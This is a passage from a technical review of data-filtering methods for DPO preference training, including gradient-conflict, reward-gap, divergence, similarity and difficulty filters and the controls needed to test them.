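Training Llama on a random half of the pairs worked as well as training it on all of them, so the smaller dataset doesn't explain ConGrad's success. The most aligned half scored 6.3 points above the random half, and the least aligned half scored 2.3 points below it. The cosine therefore helps identify which pairs are worth training on.

A much simpler filter gave most of the same benefit. It keeps the pairs with the largest reward gap, which is the difference between the grades the model gave the two answers and can be computed without gradients. This filter beat keeping a random half by 4.3 points on Llama and by 13.5 on Gemma in round 4, where ConGrad's advantage was 14.3. On Llama, ConGrad beat the filter by 1.9 points, nearly all of it from German, Arabic and Japanese. The scores for single languages mostly move in steps of a quarter of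 a point, which suggests about 200 test prompts per language and a standard error of about one point on the ten-language average. ConGrad's lead over random removal is therefore convincing, but its lead over the reward-gap filter could be partly chance.

The reward gap was also better than gradient alignment at identifying bad pairs. Llama's win rate was 57.57% after the unfiltered first round. Four more rounds on the pairs with the smallest reward gaps left it at 57.27%, while four rounds on the least aligned pairs, which ConGrad rejects, raised it to 64.06%. The rejected pairs therefore still helped the model on average.

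ConGrad's advantage on Llama took time to appear. In round 2, the first with filtering, it scored 61.88%, compared with 61.56% for random removal and 64.66% for the reward-gap filter. Each model generates its own data for the next round, so later differences reflect both the filter and the quality of the answers it had to choose from. With ConGrad, Gemma peaked at 68.57% in round 4 and then fell, which Li, Vu and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Their headline 9-point lead for Gemma compares that peak with the full-data model's best score, from round 5. When both models are compared at round 5, the lead is 5.2 points.

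They take ConGrad's gain as a sign that the languages were interfering with each other. The most direct evidence comes from comparing the jointly trained model with separate models, each trained on 1,000 prompts in a single language. For Llama, the separate models averaged 66.08% in the final round, slightly below the 66.52% of the jointly trained model, which had only 100 prompts per language. Joint training lowered the score for Chinese by 6.6 points and for Arabic by 7.3, but each language also had 90% fewer prompts. It raised the score for Italian by more than 9 points. For Gemma, joint training beat the separate models by a wide margin. If there was interference, the benefits of training on the languages together outweighed it on average.

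The results on languages not used in training also suggest that ConGrad selects pairs that are useful in general. On Hindi, Vietnamese and Russian, Llama's final win rates averaged 72.6% with ConGrad, 71.9% with the reward-gap filter and 66.8% with all the data. Both filters helped, although the consensus direction contains no gradients from these three languages and the reward-gap filter uses no information about language. On two tests of knowledge and reasoning, both models scored slightly lower with ConGrad than with all the data, but higher than the starting models.

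ConGrad and the reward-gap filter agreed on only slightly more pairs than chance would predict. In round 2, both filters kept 214 pairs, compared with 197 expected by chance. These figures imply that each filter kept about 394 of 788 pairs, so they shared 54% of their choices instead of 50%. The excess is small but, at about 2.4 standard deviations, probably not luck. Li, Vu and colleagues infer that gradient similarity also removes some noisy pairs, and suggest combining the two filters. Because the overlap is so close to chance, ConGrad is unlikely to be just a compute-heavy way to measure reward gaps.

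ConGrad may not work by removing conflict between languages. The paper does not report how often the ten average gradients conflicted, and if none did, the consensus direction would be their plain sum. ConGrad may instead favour typical pairs, whose gradients mostly reflect what all the pairs share rather than what is peculiar to one prompt. Comparing ConGrad with a filter based on the plain sum would show whether PCGrad matters.

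The model being trained produced all the labels and applied a single grading scale to every language, so none of the rejected pairs could reflect a human minority's view. Li, Vu and colleagues say that further studies with human labels may be needed. With human labels, the same cosine would also pick out pairs labelled by people who disagree with the majority.

### Agreement among several criteria

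*Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), looks for conflict between criteria instead of between gradients. Its filter comes from an extension of DPO to several criteria, such as helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness.

Suppose there are $\kappa$ criteria, each with its own reward $r_k$, and the developer wants a model with a high average reward. The derivation of DPO then gives

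$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\sum_{k} r_k(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log\rho(y) + \log Z(x)\big).$$

If an annotator compared two responses on criterion $k$ alone, the Bradley–Terry model needs the reward gap for that criterion. Solving the equation for $r_k$ and subtracting the loser's reward from the winner's gives

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \text{ on criterion } k) = \sigma(\kappa\beta m + D), \qquad D = -\sum_{k'\neq k}\big(r_{k'}(x,y_w) - r_{k'}(x,y_l)\big).$$

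The preference divergence $D$ is positive when the other criteria, taken together, favour the response the annotator rejected, and negative when they favour the chosen one. The loss on the pair is $-\log\sigma(\kappa\beta m + D)$, and its gradient has weight $\sigma(-\kappa\beta m - D)$. At the start of training, this weight is 0.05 for $D = 3$, 0.5 for $D = 0$ and 0.95 for $D = -3$, so pairs on which the criteria agree have much more influence.

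A model can learn from a conflicting pair under this loss without the pair being treated as an error. Suppose one response is better on honesty by 2 and worse on each of the other three criteria by 1. According to the Bradley–Terry model, about 88% of people who judge honesty alone will choose it. With $D = 3$, the loss over many such labels is lowest where $4\beta m + 3 = 2$, so $4\beta m = -1$. The model comes to favour the other response, because the four gaps sum to $2 - 3 = -1$. The honesty labels are accurate, and the loss combines them correctly with the other criteria.

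Zhang, Liu and colleagues turn this weighting into a filter. They keep the pairs with the most negative divergence and train on them with ordinary DPO, partly because the weighted loss needs more compute and passes errors in the estimated rewards directly into training. They prove that selecting these pairs minimises an upper and a lower bound on the weighted loss. In the proof, they compare subsets while holding fixed the limits on the margins inside and outside the subset, which assumes that the choice of pairs doesn't change how well the model learns from them.

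In practice nobody knows the true rewards, so the divergence is estimated using a 3-billion-parameter reward model trained to predict each criterion. The model's predictions are corrected for a bias towards longer answers, and the filter does worse without this correction.

The most important assumption is in the paper's definition of conflict. A pair conflicts when a single criterion favours one response and the true overall preference favours the other. The paper says such conflicts arise "primarily from data quality issues", not from real trade-offs between criteria, and finds them in nearly 30% of samples in the UltraFeedback dataset. But an answer can be more truthful and less helpful than another without anyone having made a mistake. HelpSteer, the paper's other public dataset, includes verbosity as a criterion, and a more verbose answer is often worse.

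The paper's own checks give some reason to doubt this assumption. According to an appendix, the labels for each criterion, taken separately, show no severe conflicts, and the reward model captures them reliably. If the labels for honesty and for helpfulness are each consistent, a pair on which the two criteria disagree looks like a trade-off. The assumption is reasonable in the narrower case where a developer wants only overall quality. A label for one criterion is then an imperfect substitute for a label of overall quality, and counts as an error when the two disagree.

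For each UltraFeedback prompt, the researchers paired the response with the highest average rating with a random alternative, then labelled the pair by one randomly chosen criterion. They made versions of the dataset with 10%, 20% and 30% conflict by changing how often they drew each criterion. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers against GPT-4's.

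| Training data | 10% conflict | 30% conflict |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, single-criterion labels | 21.1 | 16.4 |
| Random 30% of pairs | 19.6 | 18.8 |
| All pairs, relabelled by average rating | 22.2 | 22.2 |
| All pairs, weighted loss | 24.7 | 21.0 |
| 30% of pairs with the most negative divergence | 26.1 | 24.7 |

Raising the share of conflicting labels from 10% to 30% lowered the full-data model's score by 4.7 points. With the filter, the score fell by only 1.4 points and was the highest in both columns.

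Relabelling by the average rating keeps every pair but makes each label agree with the overall judgment, which helps separate the effect of conflict from other causes. At 10% conflict, relabelling raised the win rate by 1.1 points and the filter raised it by 5.0, so most of the filter's gain came from something other than removing conflicting labels. At 30% conflict, relabelling raised it by 5.8 points and the filter by 8.3, so conflict explains much more of the filter's gain. Zhang, Liu and colleagues suggest that even consistently labelled data contain pairs that are ambiguous or too hard for the model.

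The amount of data removed supports the same conclusion. In the version where 10% of the pairs conflicted, the filter deleted 70% of all pairs, so at least six of every seven deleted pairs had no conflict. Selection by divergence tends to keep pairs in which one response is clearly better in every respect, and such pairs may be easier to learn from for reasons unrelated to conflict.

The paper also reports training on the pairs its filter would normally reject. In a separate comparison judged by another language model, training on the 30% of pairs with the highest divergence produced a model that scored 0.63, slightly below the starting model's 0.64. The middle 30% scored 1.13, compared with 1.08 for the full data, 1.02 for random pairs and 1.24 for the pairs the filter selected. The paper concludes that the highest-divergence pairs are detrimental and should be discarded. But many of their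 labels favour the response that is worse overall, and the judge was asked for an overall rating, so training on those pairs alone would be expected to fail. The result doesn't rule out that they could help if they were mixed with other data or had their labels reversed.

At 10% conflict, training on all the data with the weighted loss worked nearly as well as the filter. The judge scored the weighted loss 1.25 and the filter 1.24, but the weighted loss was 1.4 points behind on AlpacaEval. It also took 42.1 GPU hours, against 18.6 for the filter, including the time to select pairs. At 30% conflict, the filter's lead grew to 3.7 points. The filter therefore has a practical advantage, at least when the developer wants to weight all criteria equally. Zhang, Liu and colleagues list unequal weights and protecting the worst-served criterion as alternatives for future work. With either of those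 goals, the best pairs to keep might be different.

### Filters based on quality or variety

Similar gains appear in work that doesn't measure conflict, which makes it harder to attribute the gains to removing conflicting pairs. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, built a dataset called UltraMix from five public preference datasets. They first scored every response with an independent reward model. In four of the five datasets, the chosen response scored higher than the rejected one in only 70–80% of pairs. Some of the remaining pairs are presumably mislabelled, but others may be near-ties or reward model errors.

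The first version kept only pairs with a good prompt and a chosen response that outscored the rejected one and passed a minimum reward. This left 170,000 pairs, 37% fewer than TuluDPO, the best of the original datasets. Llama-3.1-8B's average over 14 benchmarks rose slightly, from 53.96 with TuluDPO to 54.16, but its scores fell on instruction following, one of the two mathematics tests and both coding tests.

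Djuhera and colleagues suspected that the filter had removed too many useful examples of particular tasks. Restoring 17,000 mathematics and coding pairs raised the average to 55.36. Restoring 3,000 more pairs, with prompts of only average quality, raised it to 56.04 and brought the instruction-following score above TuluDPO's. The average rose at both steps for all eight models. The first addition made the dataset 10% larger, which may explain part of its effect. The second made it less than 2% larger, so the kind of pair probably mattered more than the number. All the restored mathematics and coding pairs had labels that agreed with the reward model, so the experiment did not test the effect of restoring dissenting labels. It shows that a filter can raise an average score while removing examples that particular abilities depend on.

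Work on safety data gives a different reason to doubt that agreement makes a pair valuable. *DOG-DPO* (Zhang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) selects pairs that differ from one another. It represents each pair by the difference between the model's internal representations of the two responses, $z = h(y_w) - h(y_l)$, and measures how strongly $z$ points along a set of main directions, some taken from the largest dataset and others specific to the smaller ones. It favours pairs with large differences that the pairs already chosen don't cover.

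This method chose 30,000 of 259,000 safety pairs, or 11.6%. A Llama-3.2-3B model trained on them resisted attacks on its safety training 96.6% of the time on average, compared with 81.1% for a random choice of the same size and 97.7% for the full data. When the researchers ranked pairs without the term that rewards variety, resistance fell from 95.6% to 90.8% with 10,000 pairs, but only from 96.6% to 96.1% with 30,000. Variety therefore mattered mostly when fewer pairs were chosen.

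ConGrad selects pairs that resemble the consensus and DOG-DPO selects pairs that differ from each other, yet both beat random selection. Their data and tests are too different to compare the two methods directly. Together, though, the results make it less plausible that a training pair must agree with the rest to be useful.

DOG-DPO doesn't protect dissent either, because it selects for variety of subject matter rather than opinion. Its main features are the squares of the components of $z$, which discard the signs. If two people label the same two responses in opposite ways, one pair has difference $z$ and the other has $-z$, but their squared components are identical. The method therefore treats the two pairs as near-duplicates and tends to keep only one, without favoring the majority's choice or the correct one.

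### Controls that isolate conflict

Any test of a conflict filter needs a comparison model trained on a random subset of the same size for the same number of steps. The effect of size differs greatly between datasets. Training on a random half of ConGrad's pairs barely reduced Llama's performance, whereas training on a random 11.6% of the safety pairs lowered Llama-3.2-3B's resistance to attacks by more than 16 points. Without this control, researchers can credit a filter for removing data the model didn't need, or blame it for making the dataset too small.

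Comparing against random removal doesn't control for wrong labels. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and that 60% of the wrong ones and 30% of the correct ones conflict with the average gradient. Removing every conflicting pair deletes 120 wrong labels and 240 correct ones. The error rate in the remaining 640 pairs falls from 20% to 12.5%, so training on them will probably work better than training on a random subset of the same size. But two-thirds of the deleted pairs were correct, and their conflicts may have done no harm.

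Researchers can separate the effect of removing wrong labels from the effect of removing conflict by reversing some labels themselves, so that they know which are wrong. They can then compare a model trained without the mislabelled pairs with one trained without the correct pairs that conflict with the rest of the data. If only the first model improves, the filter was helping by removing errors. The relabelling by Zhang, Liu and colleagues is a weaker test because it assumes that the average rating is correct.

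Testing whether difficulty explains the results requires a different comparison, because ambiguous pairs can have unusual gradients even when their labels are right. The ConGrad experiment compares the conflict filter with a reward-gap filter, which shows whether the simpler score works as well. A stricter test would group pairs by reward gap, length and current loss, then remove the conflicting pairs from some groups and an equal number of other pairs from matching groups. Any remaining difference in results would be easier to attribute to conflict. None of the three conflict-filtering papers reports such a test.

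To test for conflict between languages or groups of people, one could vary the reference direction as a control. For example, one could score each Korean pair against the average Korean gradient, and separately against the average gradient of the other nine languages. If conflict between languages is the problem, selecting by the second score should give better training pairs for the ten languages together than selecting by the first. If both scores work equally well, the filter is more likely to be selecting typical or clearly labelled pairs. ConGrad and the divergence study both trained on the lowest-scoring pairs, but that test only shows that a score is informative and can't distinguish between these explanations.

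If a filter removes honesty labels that clash with other criteria, researchers should measure honesty separately. If it removes a minority's labels, they should ask members of that minority to judge the results, because a judge who shares the majority's standards will count a model's move away from the minority as an improvement. A higher overall win rate therefore can't show that the deleted pairs were noise.

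## Experiments that remove similar, difficult or low-margin pairs

Another group of filters removes pairs whose two responses are very similar, hard for the model to rank, or close in quality. Papers sometimes justify all of these filters by citing gradient conflict. But similarity, difficulty and closeness in quality are separate properties, and the experiments on them support different conclusions.

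### When both responses lose probability

DPO pushes the two responses of a pair in opposite directions, which causes trouble if their gradients overlap. As before, let $a$ and $b$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and the rejected response. From the first-order formulas for a DPO step, Yuan and colleagues derive two conditions:

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w) \geq 0 \iff a \cdot b \leq \|a\|^2, \qquad \Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_l) \leq 0 \iff a \cdot b \leq \|b\|^2 .$$

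Yuan and colleagues call this dependence of each response on the other's gradient "gradient entanglement". Dividing the first condition by $\|a\|\|b\|$ shows that the chosen response gains probability only if the cosine between the gradients is at most $\|a\|/\|b\|$. When the gradients have equal length, both conditions hold at any angle. When the rejected response's gradient is twice as long as the chosen response's, the chosen response loses probability at any cosine above 0.5. When the chosen response's gradient is twice as long, the rejected response gains probability above the same cosine. They often found that the rejected response had the longer gradient, which fits the common observation that DPO lowers both probabilities.

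Shared wording makes the overlap larger. Suppose two responses differ by one word in the middle. The gradients from the words before it cancel. At the differing word, the chosen word's log-probability rises in proportion to $1 - p_w + p_l$, where $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the model's probabilities for the chosen and the rejected word. The later words are the same in both responses but follow different contexts. If the model assigns them higher probability after the chosen word, their gradients are larger in the rejected response, so the step makes them less likely overall.

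Suppose $p_w = 0.6$ and $p_l = 0.4$, so the differing word gains 0.8. Suppose also that each later word has a probability of 0.6 after the chosen word and 0.4 after the rejected one, with only one alternative at each position. In the simplified model that Yuan and colleagues analyse, each later word then loses 0.16, so six of them outweigh the gain. If the later words' probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8 instead, each loses only 0.02, and it takes more than forty to outweigh the gain.

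Yuan and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. In one dataset, the responses were single words, "Positive" or "Negative". In others, both responses continued with the same ending, either "sentiment" or "sentiment based on my judgement". The chosen response's log-probability rose when the responses were single words. It fell when they shared an ending, and fell more with the longer one. The cosine between the two responses' gradients was negative for most of training with single words. It was positive with shared endings, and larger with the longer one.

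However, the measured gradients satisfied the first condition even in the datasets where the chosen response lost probability. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the first-order approximation was too loose. The labels may also be a cause, because "Positive sentiment" is the chosen response for a happy tweet and the rejected one for a sad tweet, so training on one prompt can lower the chosen response's probability on another. The condition helps explain why both probabilities fall, but it isn't accurate enough for choosing which pairs to delete.

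### The similarity score and the safety experiment

Razin and colleagues showed that the chosen response can lose probability, which they call "likelihood displacement", even when the dataset is a single pair of one-word responses. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No", averaged over ten prompts, fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but harmless variants such as "yes" gained most.

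A theorem from Yuan and colleagues implies that the chosen word should gain probability in this situation. Their calculation assumes that only the model's last layer is trained, whereas Razin and colleagues also let the model's internal representation of the prompt change. That representation is a vector $h$. Each word $z$ has a vector $W_z$, and the word's score is $W_z \cdot h$. Training on "No" over "Never" moves $h$ in the direction $W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}}$. The subtraction can cancel most of what the two words have in common, including their negative meaning.

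For example, let the vectors for "No", "Never" and "Yes" be $(2,1)$, $(2,0)$ and $(-2,2)$. The difference between the first two is $(0,1)$. A unit step of $h$ in that direction raises the score of "No" by 1 and of "Yes" by 2, and leaves "Never" unchanged. If the model starts with probabilities of 50% for "No", 40% for "Yes" and 10% for "Never", the average score rises at a rate of 1.3. To first order, the log-probability of "No" therefore falls by 0.3 and that of "Yes" rises by 0.7, although the margin between "No" and "Never" grows. (This ignores changes to the word vectors, which would help "No".)

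For longer responses, Razin and colleagues add up the internal vectors at every position of the chosen response to get $H_w$, and do the same for the rejected response to get $H_l$. Their centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2 .$$

This has the same form as $a \cdot b - \|a\|^2$, which is positive when a DPO step lowers the chosen response's probability. But it needs no gradients, so the developer only has to run the model once on each response.

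To test the score, they trained models on groups of 512 pairs taken from five points in its ranking of the UltraFeedback dataset. Chosen responses always lost more probability in groups with higher scores. Edit distance, which measures how much of the text differs, did not predict this drop. A filter that removes pairs with nearly identical wording would therefore miss many of the pairs that cause it.

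The score also depends on response length. If every position had the same vector $h$, and the preferred and rejected responses had $n_w$ and $n_l$ tokens, the score would be $n_w(n_l - n_w)\|h\|^2$, which is positive whenever the rejected response is longer. Real vectors differ, but in Llama-3-8B over 99% of their inner products on UltraFeedback are positive, and Razin and colleagues found that in high-scoring pairs the rejected response is often the longer one. Filtering by the raw score would tend to delete pairs in which a short answer beats a long one, and those pairs are needed to keep a model from treating length as quality. Razin and colleagues used a length-normalised score to filter data.

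The safety experiment used Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. The researchers labelled refusals as better than non-refusals and used a reward model to break ties. Both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. Training on all the pairs made the models less safe. Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar drops on test prompts.

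Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest normalised scores prevented this drop and raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but refusal rates fell again when more pairs were kept. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss, which directly raises the chosen response's probability, also prevented the drop but raised refusals less than the filter did.

This is good evidence for removing some pairs, even though the comparison doesn't include training on a random 5%. A small random sample might do less damage because it changes the model less, but that wouldn't explain why refusals increased. Razin and colleagues also trained separately on pairs of two refusals and pairs of two non-refusals, which made up most of what the filter removed, and refusal rates fell both times.

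The deleted labels had little value for the task. Preferring one refusal over another doesn't teach the model to refuse, and breaking the ties at random gave similar results. In ordinary instruction-following, where two good answers may differ in important ways, the same filter could remove useful comparisons. Razin and colleagues also note that the loss of probability may often be harmless in that setting, because DPO usually improves such models.

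### Why other measurements find little overlap

Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*, found that the gradients of different responses to the same prompt were nearly perpendicular and similar in length. They had GPT-2 large write 16 continuations of "Let's talk about", each up to 64 tokens long, and compared all 120 pairs. With such gradients, a DPO step makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, as intended.

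The choice of responses probably explains most of the difference. In the model's last layer, the gradient of one token is the product of the internal vector at that position and the difference between the actual token and the model's prediction. Two gradients overlap strongly when the same token follows a similar context, as in the shared endings that Yuan and colleagues used. Continuations of such an open prompt can cover different subjects, so this happens at few positions. Their internal vectors may still be similar, but the tokens differ, which keeps the inner product of the gradients small.

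One prompt and one model are too little evidence that preference pairs usually have perpendicular gradients. Morimura and colleagues used the measurement to argue something narrower, that the quality of chosen responses matters more than that of rejected ones. If the gradients are perpendicular and equally long, a step changes the two log-probabilities by equal amounts. The probability itself then changes more for the response that is already more likely, which during DPO tends to be the chosen one.

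Their filter removes pairs with poor chosen responses. Before each pass through the data, the model being trained writes a new response to every prompt, and the filter deletes the pair if a reward model scores this response above the chosen one. On the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH dataset, with some responses replaced by ones a model generated, the filter raised the trained model's win rate against the model it started from, as judged by GPT-4o, from 54.3% to 62.8%. On the harmlessness part, the rate rose from 89.1% to 94.4%. These gains don't depend on interference between the two responses. The filter can also delete a correct comparison between two mediocre answers, on the grounds that learning to imitate the better one would hold the model back.

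### Difficult pairs and the size of the model

*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) removes pairs on which a model has high loss after training on other pairs. Its method, Selective DPO, splits the dataset into random halves, trains a model with DPO on each half, and measures that model's loss on the other half. It does this for three different splits and averages the three losses for each pair. It then keeps the pairs with the lowest average loss and trains on them from easiest to hardest. On UltraFeedback, it keeps half of the pairs.

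The paper's headline gain of 9–16% is measured in percentage points of raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2. The table compares this gain with the win rate corrected for answer length and with accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Test | Mistral-7B, DPO | Mistral-7B, Selective DPO | Llama-3-8B, DPO | Llama-3-8B, Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 12.5 | 28.9 | 15.5 | 25.3 |
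| AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | 15.1 | 27.1 | 18.2 | 24.9 |
| GSM8K | 30.4 | 14.5 | 54.8 | 48.8 |

The length correction reduces the gain from 16.4 to 12.0 points for Mistral and from 9.8 to 6.7 for Llama. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours longer responses. They took the DPO scores on AlpacaEval from an earlier paper, but also ran their own comparisons on four models and two datasets, using the same training recipe. Training on the easier pairs alone gave better results in every case. Shuffling these pairs instead of sorting them made little difference, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the difficult ones.

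They also tested whether wrong labels, a sudden change in the kind of data, or a poor learning rate could explain the harm. Reversing the labels of the hardest 40% did not help, and neither did mixing random pairs into every batch or changing the learning rate. Reversing all the labels is a weak test for wrong labels, because if 30% of them were wrong, reversing them all would leave 70% wrong. In a separate test, reversing only the labels chosen by a reward model raised the raw win rate by just 0.6 points for Mistral and 0.4 for Llama. This is better evidence that wrong labels were not the main problem, though it relies on the reward model to find them.

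Gao and colleagues instead argue that difficult pairs exceed the model's capacity. In experiments with three sizes of Qwen2.5, the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for the 14-billion-parameter model. This fits their explanation, although a larger model might also tolerate bad labels better. Their examples suggest that pairs are difficult for several reasons. Pairs around the 60th percentile of difficulty had correct labels but involved long sums or translation from Japanese into Filipino. The hardest pairs included likely labelling errors, such as one where annotators chose a rambling reply over a correct one-line answer.

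The loss of mathematical ability is consistent with this. GSM8K accuracy was lower with Selective DPO than with ordinary DPO for all four models, though by less than a point for Gemma-2-9B. Mistral's score also fell because it gave some correct answers in the wrong format. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised its accuracy from 14.5% to 28.6%, so the additional tenth of the pairs helped this skill considerably.

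### A capacity argument restated as conflict

*DharmaOCR* cites Selective DPO to support a filter meant partly to avoid "optimization conflicts due to problematic reward margins". However, Gao and colleagues studied difficulty in their Selective DPO experiments, and they neither measured gradient conflict nor offered it as an explanation. *DharmaOCR* cites a separate analysis of DPO's training dynamics alongside Selective DPO, so its argument about conflict may come from that analysis.

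One can still connect difficulty with conflict. Every pair starts with a DPO loss of $\log 2$. If we add up the one-step rule over training on the other half of the data, the loss on a held-out pair $j$ becomes approximately

$$\ell_j \approx \log 2 - \eta \sum_t g_t \cdot g_j ,$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient of the training step at time $t$, and both gradients change as the model does. A low held-out loss therefore means that the pair's gradient mostly agreed with the others, and a loss above 0.69 means that it mostly opposed them. In this sense Selective DPO resembles a filter based on a consensus direction, and it can't tell a wrong label from a correct exception either.

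A pair that teaches a rare skill can still be difficult without conflicting with other pairs. If only one translation pair involves Filipino, and no other pair does, its gradient may be almost perpendicular to the others. Its loss would stay near 0.69, which could put it in the discarded half even though it conflicts with no other pair.

*DharmaOCR* also measures something different. It compares five transcriptions of each of 23,726 documents in all ten possible pairings, then uses scores from a large language model to cut the resulting 237,260 pairs to 49,170. But Gao and colleagues found that differences in score, whether from a reward model or from GPT-4, were poor indicators of difficulty, so their results offer little support for a filter based on score margins.

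*DharmaOCR* deliberately kept pairs in which the rejected transcription had fallen into endless repetition, and this failure did become less common after DPO, as intended. Its rate fell from 1.61% to 0.20% in the 3-billion-parameter Nanonets model (from eight pages to one on a 496-page benchmark) and from 16.13% to 4.03% in the Gemma model. These figures compare models with and without DPO, so they show the effect of the preference training but not of the filter.

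### Whether to keep easy or hard pairs

*Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* recommends almost the opposite of Selective DPO. Its method, SAGE, favours pairs that the model confidently gets wrong. It skips pairs that the model already ranks correctly, because their gradients are negligible. It also aims to skip pairs whose modelled probability is near 50%, where curvature is highest. SAGE rescores pairs during training because their usefulness changes. The rank correlation between early and late checkpoints' scores fell below 0.5.

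The researchers measured whether high curvature makes training unstable. They counted a spike whenever the gradient's length was more than twice its recent median. High-curvature pairs produced spikes in 21% of the steps that included them, compared with 5% for the low-curvature pairs that SAGE keeps. On mathematics tests, models trained on SAGE's selection scored higher than those trained on the full data or on random subsets of the same size. Leaving curvature out of SAGE's selection score lowered accuracy by 2.9 points on two of the harder tests.

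The score for a single pair doesn't isolate pairs near the boundary, though. Apart from a small constant, it is the ratio $(1-p)/p$ from the ten-vote example, which is 0.05 at a modelled probability of $p = 0.95$, 1 at $p = 0.5$ and 9 at $p = 0.1$. The score falls as $p$ rises, so it ranks pairs in the same order as their loss does, and dividing by curvature only widens the gaps between scores.

Curvature can affect the full method because SAGE scores the two responses separately, adds the results and divides by their length. If the reference is the starting model, every response has $p = 0.5$ at the start of training, so the first ranking depends only on length and favours short responses.

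The two methods conflict partly because their data differ. SAGE used 4,134 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems for training, while Selective DPO used general chat data, where labels are harder to verify. A developer has more reason to keep hard pairs when someone can check the labels.

The tests also differ, since Selective DPO improved ratings of general answers but lowered accuracy in mathematics, while SAGE aimed to improve mathematics. Both sets of results fit the idea that hard pairs help on problems with checkable answers and hurt in conversations scored by a judge. SAGE's baselines do not include Selective DPO, so a direct test would have to run both filters on the same pairs and report both accuracy in mathematics and ratings of general answers.

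### Keeping close pairs with a different loss

Removing similar pairs can remove examples that teach precise distinctions. Two solutions to a problem may differ only in one wrong sign, and two medical answers may differ only in the dose. Because the rest of the pair is the same, it shows the model which detail matters. In the analysis by Yuan and colleagues, training moves the probability of the differing word in the right direction, and the harm comes from the shared words after it. That is a reason to change how the model learns from such pairs before considering whether to delete them.

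The earlier example with $a = (1,0)$ and $b = (2,1)$ shows how different losses affect a pair whose gradients overlap. The numbers are first-order changes in log-probability, in units of the step size.

| Treatment of the pair | Chosen response | Rejected response | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-1$ | $-3$ | $+2$ |
| DPO with 2.5 times the weight on $a$ | $+0.5$ | $0$ | $+0.5$ |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response | $+1$ | $+2$ | $-1$ |
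| Deletion | $0$ | $0$ | $0$ |

Giving more weight to the chosen response, for example by adding a fine-tuning term, keeps its probability from falling. The model still learns the comparison, but more slowly. Fine-tuning on the chosen response alone raises the probability of both responses. In this example, it raises the rejected response's probability more, so the model moves away from the annotator's preference.

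*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) tested supervised fine-tuning as an alternative to deletion. Its method, MixDPO, sorts pairs by the difference in their quality scores, trains on those with large differences using DPO, then switches to supervised fine-tuning for the rest. The researchers compared this with stopping after the first stage, which discards the close pairs, and with continuing to use DPO on them. All three versions had the same first stage, so they differed only in how they used the close pairs. Supervised fine-tuning on those pairs gave a notably better length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 than discarding them, but the raw win rate changed little.

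This is direct evidence that a filter can throw away useful data. But the useful part may have been the text of the chosen responses, because fine-tuning doesn't compare them with the rejected ones. Finding out whether the model learned the finer distinctions would require testing it on held-out close pairs with reliable labels. Its overall win rate could rise even if it became worse at telling similar responses apart.

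An unrelated method with the same name, in *MixDPO* (2026), keeps the comparison in every pair. It treats the strength of preference, $\beta$, as varying at random instead of fixing it, and averages the predicted probability over its possible values:

$$\ell = -\log \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\big[\sigma(\beta m)\big].$$

Suppose $\beta$ is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. At a margin of zero, the loss has the same slope as DPO with $\beta = 1$. At a margin of $-4$, where the model strongly contradicts the label, the slope is 0.46 instead of 0.98. This cuts the effect of a pair that would otherwise be among the most influential in training by about half, and the developer doesn't have to decide whether its label is an error, an unusual preference or a hard case.

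## Experiments that remove examples for opposing a chosen target

A developer can also judge training examples against an objective chosen in advance, such as validation loss or a measure of safety. Opposing that objective is a better reason to remove an example than conflicting with the rest of the data. An example's gradient may oppose the average only because the example is unusual, but if it opposes the gradient of the chosen objective, a small training step on that example makes the model worse on that objective. Removal can still be a mistake if the estimate of an example's effect is wrong, or if the objective leaves out something the developer wants.

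### From one step to a whole training run

Let $V$ be the loss on the target and $v$ its gradient. The simplest influence score is the inner product $g_i \cdot v$ from the one-step rule, which is positive when a training step on example $i$ lowers the target loss.

The classical score, which Koh and Liang brought to machine learning in 2017, estimates what would happen if the example had been missing from the whole of training. Suppose $\theta$ minimises the average loss $L$ over $n$ examples. Give example $i$ a small extra weight $\varepsilon$, so that training minimises $L + \varepsilon\,\ell_i$. At the new minimum the gradient is zero:

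$$\nabla L(\theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon\,\nabla \ell_i(\theta_\varepsilon) = 0 .$$

Differentiating with respect to $\varepsilon$ at $\varepsilon = 0$ gives $H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} + g_i = 0$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $L$. The minimum therefore moves by $-H^{-1} g_i$ per unit of weight. Deleting the example means setting $\varepsilon = -1/n$, which changes the target loss by

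$$\Delta V \approx \frac{1}{n}\, v^\top H^{-1} g_i .$$

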